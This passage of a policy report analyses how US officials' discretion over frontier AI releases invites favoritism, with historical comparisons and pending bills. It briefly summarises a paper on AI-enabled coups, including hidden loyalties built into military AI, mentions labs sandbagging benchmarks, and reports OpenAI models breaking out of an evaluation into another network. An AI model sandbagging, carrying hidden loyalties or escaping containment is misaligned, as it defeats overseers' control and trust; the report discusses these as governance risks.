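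The costs explain much of this contrast. The Pentagon wanted lasting changes to how it could use Claude, and Anthropic could do without that contract while a court considered the matter. A frontier model earns nothing from the public while it is offline, and a rival may overtake it before a judge rules. Companies under any licensing system would make the same calculation. Relationship-based approval adds a further cost, because a lawsuit against one office may sour a decision in another. Nobody can count the suits that companies didn't bring for that reason. (The cost isn't inevitable, as Anthropic was suing the administration when Wiles and Bessent met Amodei in April.)

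The Pentagon suit is easier to attribute to how officials treated Anthropic. Companies often sue over ordinary rules, but Anthropic complained that officials had punished it for its views, and the San Francisco court agreed. Anthropic would have had no basis for that complaint if officials had treated it like any other company.

Employees have played little part in this. The Project On Government Oversight counts company insiders among the industry's critics, but the concerns it lists are about the effects and dangers of AI, not how officials clear models. The organized protest against the Fable controls came from cybersecurity executives and experts.

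### Did companies ask for clear rules?

A company that expects favors has little reason to want published criteria, because they would give its rivals the same certainty. But a company that mainly wants to plan its launches should want them even if it gets on well with the White House. Companies' requests after June are therefore some evidence of how useful they thought their connections were.

Anthropic made the clearest request for formal rules. On the day of the shutdown, it called for a statutory process with clear standards, based on technical facts. It had argued for government oversight of frontier AI for years, which suggests the request was more than the complaint of a company out of favor. Anthropic is also working with other companies to draft a severity scale for safeguard flaws, which would give officials a firmer standard to apply.

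OpenAI had better relations with the administration but still wasn't content. Altman wrote in his memo that government-approved partner lists were "not our preferred long term model" and that the company would work toward "a more sustainable approach". This is the more telling request because relationship-based approval should have suited OpenAI best. It is also vague, since a sustainable approach might mean published criteria or just shorter delays.

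The single national rulebook that Leading the Future wants would provide some clarity, but its purpose is to override state laws, not to specify what companies must demonstrate about a model before releasing it. The September accord doesn't specify this either. When asked about the accord's force, Trump said he considered it morally binding.

There is little sign so far that Anthropic has lost interest in clear rules since the president started inviting Amodei to dinner. CBS News' *Trump had private dinner with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) still described him as calling for safeguards that Trump had rejected. This suggests that the company's interest in rules did not depend only on being out of favor.

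## Who gains power when officials can choose whose model is released?

Officials gain bargaining power over companies that court them in the hope of getting their own models released. Political leaders, favored firms and security agencies can also benefit from that power. How much they gain depends mainly on how far ahead a held-back model is of what everyone else can use, and how long it stays ahead.

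### What a leader can trade

North, Wallis and Weingast (2006), in *A Conceptual Framework for Interpreting Recorded Human History*, offer a theory of why rulers restrict markets. They imagine two armed leaders in a place without a government. Neither dares to disarm, because the other might attack. But if each recognizes the other's control over land and workers, both earn more than they would at war. Fighting would destroy the extra income, so both have a reason to keep the peace. Rulers can hold a larger coalition together in the same way, by allowing only people whose support they need to run profitable organizations. North and colleagues call this a limited access order, and think most societies of the past 10,000 years have worked this way. In about two dozen countries, which they call open access orders, competition among companies and among political parties keeps order instead.

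Early clearance for a frontier model would be a good privilege for a leader to hand out, because competitors don't have it, the leader gives up nothing by granting it, and the company needs it again for the next model. A company that owes its clearance to a friendship with the president also has a reason to help the president's party stay in power.

One market with a gatekeeper doesn't make the United States a limited access order. North and colleagues argue that politics and the economy tend to be open or closed together, and that a lasting change in one requires a change in the other. Courts, journalists and opposition politicians may force the AI market open, or a closed market may weaken political competition if AI becomes a large enough part of the economy. The theory gives no threshold for how large that is.

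A leader could also ask for favorable content. The Center for American Progress, citing an executive order against "woke AI," says it is easy to imagine the administration secretly demanding control over a model's answers as a condition of release. There is no evidence that it has done so. China does impose political conditions on models' answers, but it publishes them in a national standard, so developers at least know what they are.

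Labs also want government contracts, and RUSI expects this to make them offer early access even when they dislike the idea. It also worries that without a shared standard, each lab has to bargain alone, and a company that the Pentagon has just labeled a supply chain risk can hardly refuse. RUSI fears that governments will capture the labs, the reverse of the usual fear that an industry will capture its regulator. Trump and other officials have also favored taking shares in AI companies, after the government acquired a 10 percent stake in the chipmaker Intel. If the government owned part of one lab while reviewing its competitors' models, it would profit from their delays.

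Foreign governments want access too. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) quotes an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates asking for trusted partners to be "included in the process". The European Union and several European governments had just joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure AI supply chains, while the White House was restricting their access to frontier models. A president who controls access could offer it in return for joining such efforts, though nobody has shown that these governments joined in the hope of getting it.

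The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that even a well-meant regulatory choke point would "inevitably" become "a tool of political power" for a later administration. That is too strong, since many licensing offices have passed from one party to another without this happening. But a later administration would inherit the partner list with no published criteria to constrain its choices.

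### A hypothetical election

The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical case. Shortly before an election, the administration names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner and gives it the newest AI models. It leaves the Democratic National Committee off the list and tells no one. There are no reports of this happening, and a Democratic administration could do the same to Republicans.

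The advantage would depend on when the early access came and how long it lasted. OpenAI's approved partners had GPT-5.6 to themselves for about 12 days, while everyone else could use the best public models from other labs. Twelve days would hardly matter to a campaign in March, but in late October a party with a better model for testing messages or finding weak points in its own network might gain a little, which could be enough in a close race. The gain would be much larger if the strongest models stayed with partners for a year.

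Voters might also find out about favoritism too late to punish a president for it. The government doesn't publish the list, so they would probably learn of it from a leak, perhaps after the election.

### The companies in the room

The White House previewed its unpublished review framework to invited companies on August 4. Accounts of the guest list differ. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites a source who said that only a handful of companies were in the room. Fortune (2026) had reported that "a variety of smaller companies" attended alongside large ones. In September, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that officials had generally excluded smaller and open-source companies from their talks. The accounts are compatible if a few small companies attended and most did not.

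Many of the companies that weren't invited lost little at first. Caputo and Curi report that the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks, and that many companies with less advanced systems will probably fall outside it. But it doesn't clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk", so a startup with a strong model can't tell whether officials expect to see it, while a competitor at the meeting could have asked. Semafor reported industry concern that companies that weren't briefed might not volunteer for review because they know too little about it.

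The reported exemption for open models could help their developers catch up, since they face fewer obstacles before a launch. But according to Nolan, some of these developers fear that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". A hospital purchasing manager who knows nothing about the review might well treat it as a seal of quality.

Twenty-eight organizations, from Americans for Prosperity on the right to Public Citizen on the left, signed Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). They told Trump that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could entrench those companies' models and let them capture the regulator. It is too early to test this with sales figures. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain the framework under the Freedom of Information Act. The government soon sent it 132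 pages, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that they revealed very little.

### How a head start grows

Suppose two companies make hospital software, and only one is a trusted partner with early access to a new model. It spends a month using the model to find and repair flaws in its product. When the model becomes public, attackers can use it against both products, but the second company hasn't finished its repairs. Some hospitals switch to the first company and sign five-year contracts, which continue after the second company catches up on repairs and the security advantage ends.

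A model that speeds up research can produce a lead that keeps growing, because better research tools help build even better ones. The 2025 paper *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* explains that if growth is faster than exponential, a small initial lead becomes proportionally larger, even when everyone is on the same growth path.

Suppose the 46 days between the approvals of Northfield and Calder, the two invented labs, leave Calder 1.5 months behind on the same path. If capability doubles every six months, Northfield's capability is always 2^(1.5/6) times Calder's, a lead of about 19 percent. Suppose instead that capability grows as 1/(T − t), where t is today's date in months and T is the date at which the curve would become infinite. (No real technology could follow such a curve all the way, but one might for a while.) Northfield's lead, as a fraction of Calder's capability, is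 then 1.5/(T − t).

| Months left until T | Lead with steady doubling | Lead with accelerating growth |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 19% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 19% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 19% | 100% |

Calder could use its model internally while it waits for approval, so a delay wouldn't necessarily put it behind in research, though it would lose revenue and with it some money for chips. However, Nolan reads the framework's limit on employee access during the review as covering the company's own staff. If that is right, a slow review also slows the lab's research, and an official could hold a lab back without refusing it anything. If the limit applies only to government employees, the effect is much smaller.

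### What the security agencies get

Under the June order, the government can see a model before any trusted partner does, which RUSI calls a "preview before the preview". With a month of exclusive access to a model that is very good at finding flaws, an agency could compile a long list of weaknesses in widely used software. It could report them to the software's makers or keep some for spying. The NSA both defends American systems and breaks into foreign ones, so it has reasons to do either.

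The NSA had this kind of access before the order. In April, Caputo and Curi reported that it was using Anthropic's Mythos model while the Pentagon argued in court that Anthropic's tools threatened national security. TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* relays a Financial Times report that the agency later began exploring the model for offensive operations, after testing its own systems and then Microsoft's for vulnerabilities. It is unclear whether the agency has used Mythos in a live operation.

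Caputo and Curi found that CISA, the civilian agency that helps to protect banks and power plants, had no access to Mythos in April. CISA has since gained a role in developing the benchmark for the review. But the spring arrangement shows that an intelligence agency can get early access before the agency that advises the likely victims.

Officials may also limit other users to protect their own supply. The White House objected in April to Anthropic's plan to let roughly 70 more organizations use Mythos. A Bloomberg story carried by The Edge Singapore reported that officials worried partly that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve them all without slowing the government's work. Anthropic replied that "Compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). If the worry was real, the government was acting more like a large customer protecting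 its access than like a safety regulator.

Much of this is legitimate, because governments need to know what a dangerous model can do. Britain's intelligence services have access to Mythos too. The agencies' most important gain may be control over information. When the officials who know a model's abilities also help decide who else may use it, outsiders can't easily argue that the officials are exaggerating the danger. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of a bill to put oversight under civilians, told Fortune that oversight should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus".

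### A crowded market with few gatekeepers

China is evidence against the claim that official discretion always concentrates a market. The CAC has accepted more than 1,200 generative AI services, and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI all compete with strong models.

But the list counts permissions and doesn't show how many customers each service has. If one of those services had 60 percent of users, the market would be more concentrated than one with ten services of equal size. There is also no Chinese market without the filing system to compare it with.

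Angela Huyue Zhang's 2024 book *High Wire* suggests a different kind of concentration. It describes Chinese regulation of technology companies as swinging between leniency and crackdown. While top leaders want growth, agencies go easy on companies, and problems build up before the leaders notice. Once the leaders signal displeasure, agencies rush to show zeal and often punish companies too harshly. This scares investors and hurts the economy, so the leaders ask for leniency again. In November 2020, less than two weeks after Jack Ma publicly criticized financial regulators, officials halted the huge share sale of his company Ant Group. The following April they fined its affiliate Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion). By 2022 leaders were promising to support the industry.

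If Zhang is right, permission granted in a lenient year is a poor guide to how officials will treat a company after the next policy swing. More than a thousand AI services can compete hard for customers while all their owners depend on the same few officials, and market shares don't measure that dependence. This arrangement also differs from a limited access order, because Chinese leaders can keep control of AI companies without keeping many of them out of the market. The companies have some collective protection, since crackdowns have hurt the economy enough to make leaders retreat, but that didn't restore Ant's share sale.

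### From exclusive access to a seizure of power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group could take over a country with AI that surpasses top human experts. Even dictators need soldiers and civil servants, who might refuse to obey them. The paper describes three ways AI could remove this protection. Leaders could replace people with AI systems loyal only to the leaders themselves. Someone inside a lab could build a hidden loyalty into systems that the army later uses. Or a few people could gain exclusive access to superhuman abilities in hacking, weapons design or political strategy.

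Control of deployment matters most when it gives one group exclusive access. Davidson and colleagues reason that if everyone had the same AI abilities, different groups could keep each other in check. They expect fewer labs to stay at the frontier as costs rise, and they think the leader could extend its advantage by lobbying for restrictions on competitors, with national security as a plausible excuse. Heads of state could use the same excuse to demand access to a lab's most powerful systems. An official who can hold back a competitor's model and choose the early users of a friend's model could therefore help create the imbalance that Davidson and colleagues fear.

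The size of the imbalance depends on how fast AI progresses. Davidson estimates a 40 percent chance that better software alone would bring three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research. If that happened, a four-month lead would resemble the gap between GPT-2 and ChatGPT.

They recommend sharing powerful abilities with several independent groups and giving governments more oversight of the labs, but they don't conclude that labs should release everything. A trusted-partner list could therefore make a coup harder if it included Congress, the opposition and competing labs, which could use the models to detect and resist an abuse of power. A list of only the president's allies could make a coup easier. Outsiders can't tell which kind the American list is, because officials haven't published it.

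The argument is speculative. It concerns AI far beyond what existed when Davidson and colleagues wrote, and they make no claim about how many people would want to seize power. Nobody could take over a country with a 12-day head start on GPT-5.6. Release control is more worrying as a precedent, because officials could already be used to choosing early users in secret by the time a head start gives a much larger advantage.

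### Did executives already have this power?

Government control may only move concentrated power from the labs to officials. According to Quartz (2026), the labs used their own judgment about access before the government stepped in. RUSI traces the practice to 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages and shared it with selected partners. Anthropic gave Mythos to about 40 organizations in April 2026 and named only 12 of them. Organizations that the labs turned down had no right to a hearing. Voters did not choose the labs' executives and cannot vote them out, whereas they can remove a president.

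*The AI Risk Spectrum* says that power can concentrate in companies or in the state, with similar outcomes for ordinary people. The cost of training would probably have concentrated frontier AI even if officials had no say over whose models are released. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) discusses a joint public-private project led by the United States and concedes that it would concentrate power, but only from perhaps four projects to perhaps one.

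That step from four to one matters, though, because an official can hold back every American lab's model at once. An executive could withhold only one company's model, so a bank that Anthropic turned down could try OpenAI. The state also has powers that no lab has, such as procurement law and export controls, and in 2026 it used both against the same company within four months.

Executives still have power too. The White House insists that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies", and no official can make a lab release a model it wants to keep to itself. In practice, a wide release now needs both sides to agree. This is a useful check on a reckless launch, but it also makes exclusive access easier to preserve, since one refusal is enough to keep a model among a few users.

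Elections justify giving officials this power only if voters can see how they use it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that neither concentrated nor wide access is automatically safe, and that much depends on accountability and whether people can contest decisions. The labs did badly on both counts, and a secret government list does little better, because it adds an elected official to the process but hides that official's choices.

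### How much open models limit a gatekeeper

An official's approval matters only to the extent that the held-back model is better than the best one anyone can download. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark, according to The Next Web. The American framework is reportedly not meant to restrict open models after their release. Even without open models, other developers tend to catch up. Davidson and colleagues report that the cost of training a frontier model rises about 2.5 times a year, while the computation needed to match a given level of performance falls about threefold a year. Smaller developers can therefore often match a frontier model within a year or two. An official who held a model back for that long would mostly hurt an American company.

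This is probably the strongest practical limit on favoritism in AI approval, but it still leaves plenty of room for favoritism. A good result on one benchmark doesn't make two models equal, and RUSI notes that closed models kept an advantage in the most difficult part of hacking, working out how to exploit a flaw. That is the ability officials most want to control. A gap of a few months is also long enough to cover an election campaign or a round of hospital contracts, and it would matter more if progress accelerated as in the table above.

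Open models are also a less secure limit than they seem, because many of the strongest come from Chinese companies, which Beijing could tell to stop publishing their weights. Zhang's account gives little reason to assume that Beijing's present leniency will last. The value of an American official's favor therefore depends partly on officials in China.

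## When is official discretion better than fixed rules, and what keeps it from becoming favoritism?

Officials will have to judge some AI models case by case, because nobody knows how to write a law that lists every dangerous ability in advance and sets a pass mark for each. Case-by-case judgment gives officials more chances to do favors than such a law would, so it matters how much discretion they need and what stops them from using it to help their friends.

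### Why officials need some room

AI companies release models faster than agencies can write regulations. Neil Chilson, whom Frazier and Rozenshtein cite, noted six releases in a recent three-month period. The U.S. House of Representatives' pending *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give officials 180 days to write its basic regulations. Any later change to its thresholds would have to wait at least another 180 days, whereas the NSA could revise a classified benchmark over a weekend.

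Published thresholds also become outdated. The FRONTIER Act would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it counts fine-tuning, which closes one way around the limit. But a 2024 estimate from Anson Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI found that the computation needed to match a given level of performance falls about threefold a year. At that rate, a developer could match a model at today's threshold after two years with roughly 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, and the law would not cover it. The bill lets officials raise the threshold but not lower it. This protects small developers from unexpected regulation, but only Congress could lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient.

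Companies can also prepare for a test they have seen. In Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, Siméon Campos, who founded an AI startup, warned that labs could try to game benchmarks to escape regulation. A developer might train its model to do badly on the one skill officials score, while leaving closely related skills intact.

The case for discretion is strongest in an emergency. Suppose testers discover that a public model will write working attacks on hospital software for anyone who phrases the request a certain way. The company can switch the model off in minutes, but if officials had to give notice and hold a hearing before ordering it to, attackers would have weeks to use the model. A mistaken shutdown would cost the company and its customers a lot of money, but they could recover, while some patients might not recover from an attack.

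Denying officials a formal role doesn't remove their discretion. Frazier and Rozenshtein quote Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, who called that arrangement "opaque and essentially lawless", with officials getting access through back channels on terms that change from case to case. They also admit that a secret benchmark and a trusted-partner list let officials pick winners and losers, but they consider that drawback acceptable. Their argument supports having a settled process more than giving officials broad discretion within it.

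### What rules offer

Companies mostly want rules so that they can plan. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, told Axios that he supports clear regulation but that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target". Customers need to plan too. Five Democratic senators argued in an August 3 letter (Senator Schiff's office, 2026) that companies and allied governments would turn to Chinese models if American ones could disappear without notice. Their evidence is weak, because they mention a Chinese lab whose share price roughly doubled after the Fable shutdown, and share prices move for many reasons. But their reasoning is sound for a bank choosing which model to build its systems on.

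The senators also asked how officials would distinguish "isolated jailbreaks" (ways around a model's safeguards) from fixable vulnerabilities and from abilities that are too dangerous to release. They asked for consistent treatment of developers with comparable models, which is close to the name swap. If officials had published definitions of these categories before June, outsiders could have argued about which one Amazon's finding fit. Instead, they had to guess whether the Commerce Department would have treated OpenAI the same way.

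Judges need a published standard too, so that they can check whether an AI model met it. Without one, a court can ask only whether the official acted reasonably, and an official who cites national security often passes that test. A published standard also reduces what a company can gain from access to officials. In the toy model of a lab with two budgets, when officials gave relationships no weight, the lab spent nothing on them.

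Another invented example shows when discretion is worth the favoritism that comes with it. Suppose that ten of the next hundred models are dangerous and that a published rule would catch six of them. An expert official with full discretion would catch nine if impartial, but this one clears every model from companies with friends in the capital. If those companies build a share f of the dangerous models, the official catches 9(1 − f), which is more than the rule catches as long as f is below one-third. If developers learn to train around the rule and it catches only three, the official catches more until f reaches two-thirds.

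Combining a fixed rule with official discretion does better than either alone. Suppose the official may add scrutiny but never waive the rule, and would spot everything the rule catches. Friends' models are then held to the rule, while everyone else's are also subject to the official's judgment. If f is the share of dangerous models that come from friends, the combination catches 6f + 9(1 − f), or 9 − 3f, dangerous models. At f = one-third, it catches eight, while the rule or the official alone catches six.

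This arithmetic counts only dangerous models and leaves out safe ones that an official holds back because the company has annoyed someone. Giving officials the power to add scrutiny makes that abuse easier. A minimum standard that nobody can waive limits favors to friends, but limiting retaliation requires a different safeguard, such as a deadline after which the company may deploy the model.

### Which parts of a decision need flexibility

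Officials who decide whether a model can be deployed need a standard for how much danger is too much and a test that measures the model against it. After they decide, they may also give reasons and allow an appeal. Most arguments for discretion concern the test or the decision, but people also use them to defend keeping the standard, the reasons and the appeal informal.

Officials can make the standard public. For example, they could announce that they will review any model able to find an unknown flaw in widely used software and turn it into a working attack without expert help. Attackers would learn nothing useful from this, and a startup would have a fair idea of whether the review applied to it. Officials may need to revise the standard every few months, but they can publish each version before they apply it. A coalition took roughly the same position in a September 9 letter from Americans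 for Responsible Innovation. The groups accept that parts of the White House framework may have to stay confidential, but they want its standards, requirements, structure and operational details made public.

The test needs secrecy and frequent change more than any other part of the process. Testers also need freedom to improvise so they can follow up on odd behavior. They can still put the same effort into testing each company's model, and they could publish old questions after a year or so, when newer models have made them obsolete.

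Officials need discretion to decide close cases, such as a model that is slightly over the threshold but has unusually strong safeguards, and they may also need to act quickly. Speed and secrecy don't justify never giving reasons, because officials can explain an emergency decision a few days later and put secret evidence in a classified annex. Appeals need the least flexibility, because the order can stay in force during the appeal and judges can read classified evidence in private.

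Officials could defend sending the June letter to Anthropic within a day, if they were right about the danger. But the need for speed doesn't explain why the company had to negotiate for 18 days without a published list of what it had to fix.

### How other systems moved from favor to rules

Before 1838, almost anyone who wanted to open an incorporated bank in New York needed a special act of the legislature. The Albany Regency, the Democratic organization around Martin Van Buren, steered these charters toward its supporters. Legislators also appointed commissioners to hand out each new bank's shares, which often rose in price at once, and the commissioners could save them for party friends. The state constitution of 1821 had tried to restrain this favoritism by requiring two-thirds of each house to approve a charter, but the requirement made charters scarcer and so more valuable as favors.

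The economic historian Howard Bodenhorn treats New York's general banking law of April 1838 as a reform of a corrupt system. The law passed after the opposition Whigs won the state assembly following the financial panic of 1837. It let any group with $100,000 of capital open a bank if it deposited approved securities with a state official to back its banknotes, so officials no longer chose among applicants. Some early banks failed when the bonds they had deposited lost value, and the state responded by narrowing the list of acceptable bonds rather than returning to special charters.

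Michigan had passed a similar law a year earlier and enforced it badly. Bankers reportedly moved chests of coin from one bank to the next, just ahead of the inspectors, and most of the new banks soon collapsed. The law had removed favoritism, but applicants could prepare for its test.

New York's rule worked fairly well because the deposit was easy to check and directly protected the people at risk, the banknote holders. Frontier models have no equivalent yet. A lab could deposit money to pay for accidents, but not enough to cover the worst ones. New York's politics are a better guide for AI. The reform came when the party that had profited from the old system lost power in a crisis, which suggests that AI rules might be easiest to pass when both parties can imagine the other controlling the list of trusted partners.

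American drug approval has had detailed rules for decades. Since 1962 a company has had to provide "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that its drug works. Since the 1990s the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has also aimed to finish its reviews within a set time, usually ten months for an ordinary review and six for a priority one. If the agency turns down a drug, it tells the company what was missing, and the company can ask for a hearing and eventually go to court.

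Political interference still happens. In 2011 the health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, overruled the FDA's commissioner, who had concluded that the emergency contraceptive Plan B One-Step was safe to sell without a prescription to girls under 17. In 2013 a federal judge, Edward Korman, ordered the agency to make emergency contraception available without age limits and called the secretary's decision "politically motivated, scientifically unjustified". He could compare her decision with the agency's own scientific findings and its treatment of other drugs. But his order came twelve years after advocates first petitioned for wider access in 2001.

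An approval granted as a favor can be harder to reverse than a refusal. In 2008 the FDA cleared Menaflex, a knee implant, over the objections of its scientific reviewers. The agency later found that members of Congress from New Jersey, the manufacturer's home state, had pressed for the clearance. The FDA withdrew it, but in 2014 a federal appeals court ruled that the agency had used the wrong procedure, so rules that protect companies against arbitrary decisions also protected one that had benefited from political pressure.

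In 2025 the FDA also added a faster route with looser criteria. It began awarding "national priority" vouchers, which promise a decision within one or two months to companies whose drugs serve goals such as affordability or domestic manufacturing. That November it gave vouchers for drugs from Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk as the two companies agreed to price cuts with the White House. A government can reasonably bargain for cheaper medicine, but the speed of a safety review then depends on a deal unrelated to safety, and a company with better access to the White House is better placed to make one.

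This record supports a weaker version of Londoño's view that drug-style review would be less bad than the informal American system for AI. Londoño's claim that an established process "guarantees due process" is too strong for the Plan B case, where the FDA's rules did not prevent interference but did leave evidence that a judge and the agency's own investigators could use.

Under the European Union's AI Act, by contrast, a developer doesn't need permission to release a general-purpose model. The law itself lists the developer's duties, such as documenting the model, and adds more for models with "systemic risk", including safety testing, incident reports and protection against theft. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such a risk, and the developer has to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks.

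The Commission can still add a smaller model to the list, based on factors such as its abilities and number of users, or accept a developer's argument that a larger one doesn't belong there. It also decides whom to investigate, whether to demand that a company restrict or withdraw a model, and how large a fine to impose. A company can challenge these decisions in the EU's courts. The main opening for favoritism is regulatory forbearance, in which a regulator chooses not to enforce a rule against a particular company. During trade talks with Washington, for example, the Commission could spare an American lab by never opening a case, and a rival would find that hard to challenge. But forbearance after release helps a company less than early clearance does, because its competitors are free to launch too.

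### Safeguards and their gaps

Each of the usual safeguards closes one route to favoritism and leaves another open.

| Safeguard | Route it closes | Route it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Inventing a requirement for one company | Writing the criteria to suit a friend |
| Written reasons | Refusing a company without stating a ground | Quick approvals, which officials rarely have to explain |
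| Time limits | Endless delay for a critic | Faster treatment for a friend within the limit |
| Logs of contacts | Private lobbying of the examiner | Messages through someone whom the log doesn't cover |
| Recusal | Examiners judging a former employer or an investment | Friendship, party loyalty and orders from above |
| Independent testers | Officials shading a test result | Labs choosing a lenient tester |
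| Appeal | Unjust refusals | Unjust approvals, and companies too nervous to sue |
| Expiry of emergency orders | Keeping a restriction in place as a punishment | Renewals, or a short order timed to spoil a launch |
| Careers tied to safety results | Overlooking danger at a friend's company | Hiding accidents, or turning down unfamiliar applicants |

Combining safeguards closes some of the gaps. Calder lost 46 days even though the country had a published pass mark, a deadline and a right of appeal, because no rule set the order in which the examiner read the files. The country could require examiners to take files in the order they arrive and sign a written reason for any exception, and it could log every contact about a pending file. The president's office could still ask for Northfield to go first, but the call would appear in the log and the examiner would have to explain the change in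 writing.

Contact logs are practical, too. The Federal Communications Commission already requires people who lobby it on many pending matters to file a public summary of what they said, usually within two business days. In AI, such logs may make engineers less willing to tell an official about a problem they only half understand. An agency could log the time and names immediately but keep the technical content of safety reports confidential.

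Testers' independence depends on how they are chosen. If a lab chooses and pays its own tester, a lenient one will attract business. After Shenzhen moved to registration-based stock listings, connections through accounting firms seemed to matter more. An agency could assign testers by lottery from a licensed pool and pay them from a fee on all developers. Officials would still decide who gets into the pool, but they wouldn't know which company's model each tester would later examine.

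Unjust approvals need their own safeguard, because the approved company won't appeal. Rivals or public-interest groups could have the right to ask an inspector general to review an approval. The approval should stay in force during the review, or companies would use complaints to delay each other.

Tying officials' careers to safety worked in the Chinese provinces that Fisman and Wang studied, though officials may also have hidden deaths. This approach would be hard to copy for frontier AI because accidents are so rare that an examiner could retire before a bad decision came to light. A second team could re-examine a random sample of approved models, so that examiners could be held accountable for their decisions before anything went wrong.

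None of the safeguards in the table reliably stops an order from the top. Sebelius had no stake in a drug company and gave written reasons, so rules requiring both would not have stopped her. Job protection for the chief examiner might help, but the Supreme Court has been narrowing Congress's power to stop presidents from firing senior officials. The best remaining protection is probably publicity, followed by a court that can act within weeks.

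### What Congress has proposed

Two House bills from July 2026 would give officials emergency powers over AI models. The FRONTIER Act comes from a Republican, Jay Obernolte, and a Democrat, Lori Trahan. Ted Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would also require large developers to be able to shut down their systems.

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
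| Who decides | The commerce secretary | The homeland security secretary, through the head of CISA |
| Trigger | An imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | An incident that has already happened, such as loss of control, or unintended behavior that causes 10 deaths or $100 million in damage |
| Reasons | A preliminary basis at first, then a full written finding for a final order | A report to Congress |
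| Appeal | A hearing run by the commerce department; a court only after a final order, except on constitutional claims | A petition to the secretary within 48 hours, and a federal appeals court |
| Expiry | 45 days for a provisional order; 90 for a final one, renewable on a new finding | None |

The bills have opposite weaknesses. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company could go to court soon after an order, but the order would never expire on its own. If the secretary ignored the company's petition for five days, the petition would count as refused, whereas under the EU's Services Directive an authority's silence normally counts as approval. The act's trigger is also oddly narrow, because it leaves out incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". In July OpenAI models broke out of an internal evaluation and into another company's network, as the five senators describe in their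 letter. Lawyers could argue at length about whether that happened during a test.

The FRONTIER Act sets better deadlines but gives companies worse access to judges. A shutdown as long as Fable's 18 days would end well within the 45-day limit, before a court could consider anything but constitutional claims. The company could have a hearing, but the secretary may appoint the officer who conducts it. The secretary would have to prepare a technical assessment only "if the Secretary has published methods" that bear on the finding, which gives officials a reason not to publish any.

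It would still have improved on what happened in June. The commerce secretary would have had to give Anthropic notice and a chance to fix the problem, or explain in writing why there was no time. The order would have had to state the conditions for lifting it and describe any possible fix. Congress would have received a copy within three days. Anthropic and the administration could hardly have disagreed afterward about whether the company had 90 minutes or 24 hours.

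The bill would also make its emergency section the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could get around this by giving a different reason. The Commerce Department justified the June letter by the danger that Anthropic's models might reach foreign military intelligence, and a court would have to decide whether that danger counted as an imminent catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Representative Trahan's office mentions no rules on who gets early access to a model, so the trusted-partner list would probably remain as open to favors as it is now.

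Outside emergencies, the FRONTIER Act relies on registration and auditing instead of approval. Large developers would have to file a statement with the government, and privately held ones would have to name anyone who owns 5 percent or more of the company. That might reveal whether an official's family had invested in a lab, which worries the Center for American Progress. The largest developers would each hire a licensed verifier, who would report at least every six months on whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. Two honest verifiers could easily disagree about that, and the developer would choose which one to hire. The bill tries to make up for this with conflict-of-interest rules, and an official could revoke the license of a verifier who approved a model that turned out to be unsafe.

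The Center for American Progress wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Disclosure and court review would address problems that the June cases exposed. An override is riskier, because members of Congress also lobby for companies, as they did in the Menaflex case.

Obernolte and Trahan's larger proposal, the Great American AI Act, is a 269-page discussion draft that they released in June for comment, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would override state AI laws for three years. The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of it, would also block new state requirements on catastrophic risk in areas such as auditing and incident reporting. In a September 16 letter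 to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups instead asked for a federal minimum that states could add to, binding government standards, and mandatory independent audits. State laws could provide some protection against favoritism in Washington, since a friend of the president would still have to comply with California law, but they would also give companies more officials to seek favors from.

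None of these bills is close to becoming law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending in committee since July 23, and PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* shows Lieu's bill in committee too. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse.

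The White House could meet the coalition's narrower request, to publish its framework, without a new law. In early October two Democratic senators were also asking how much the industry had influenced the document, according to Gold (2026), in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*. The Super Intelligence Force may produce something before Congress does. It began work in mid-October and told labs to report incidents, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Its 120-day clock should run out in February 2027.
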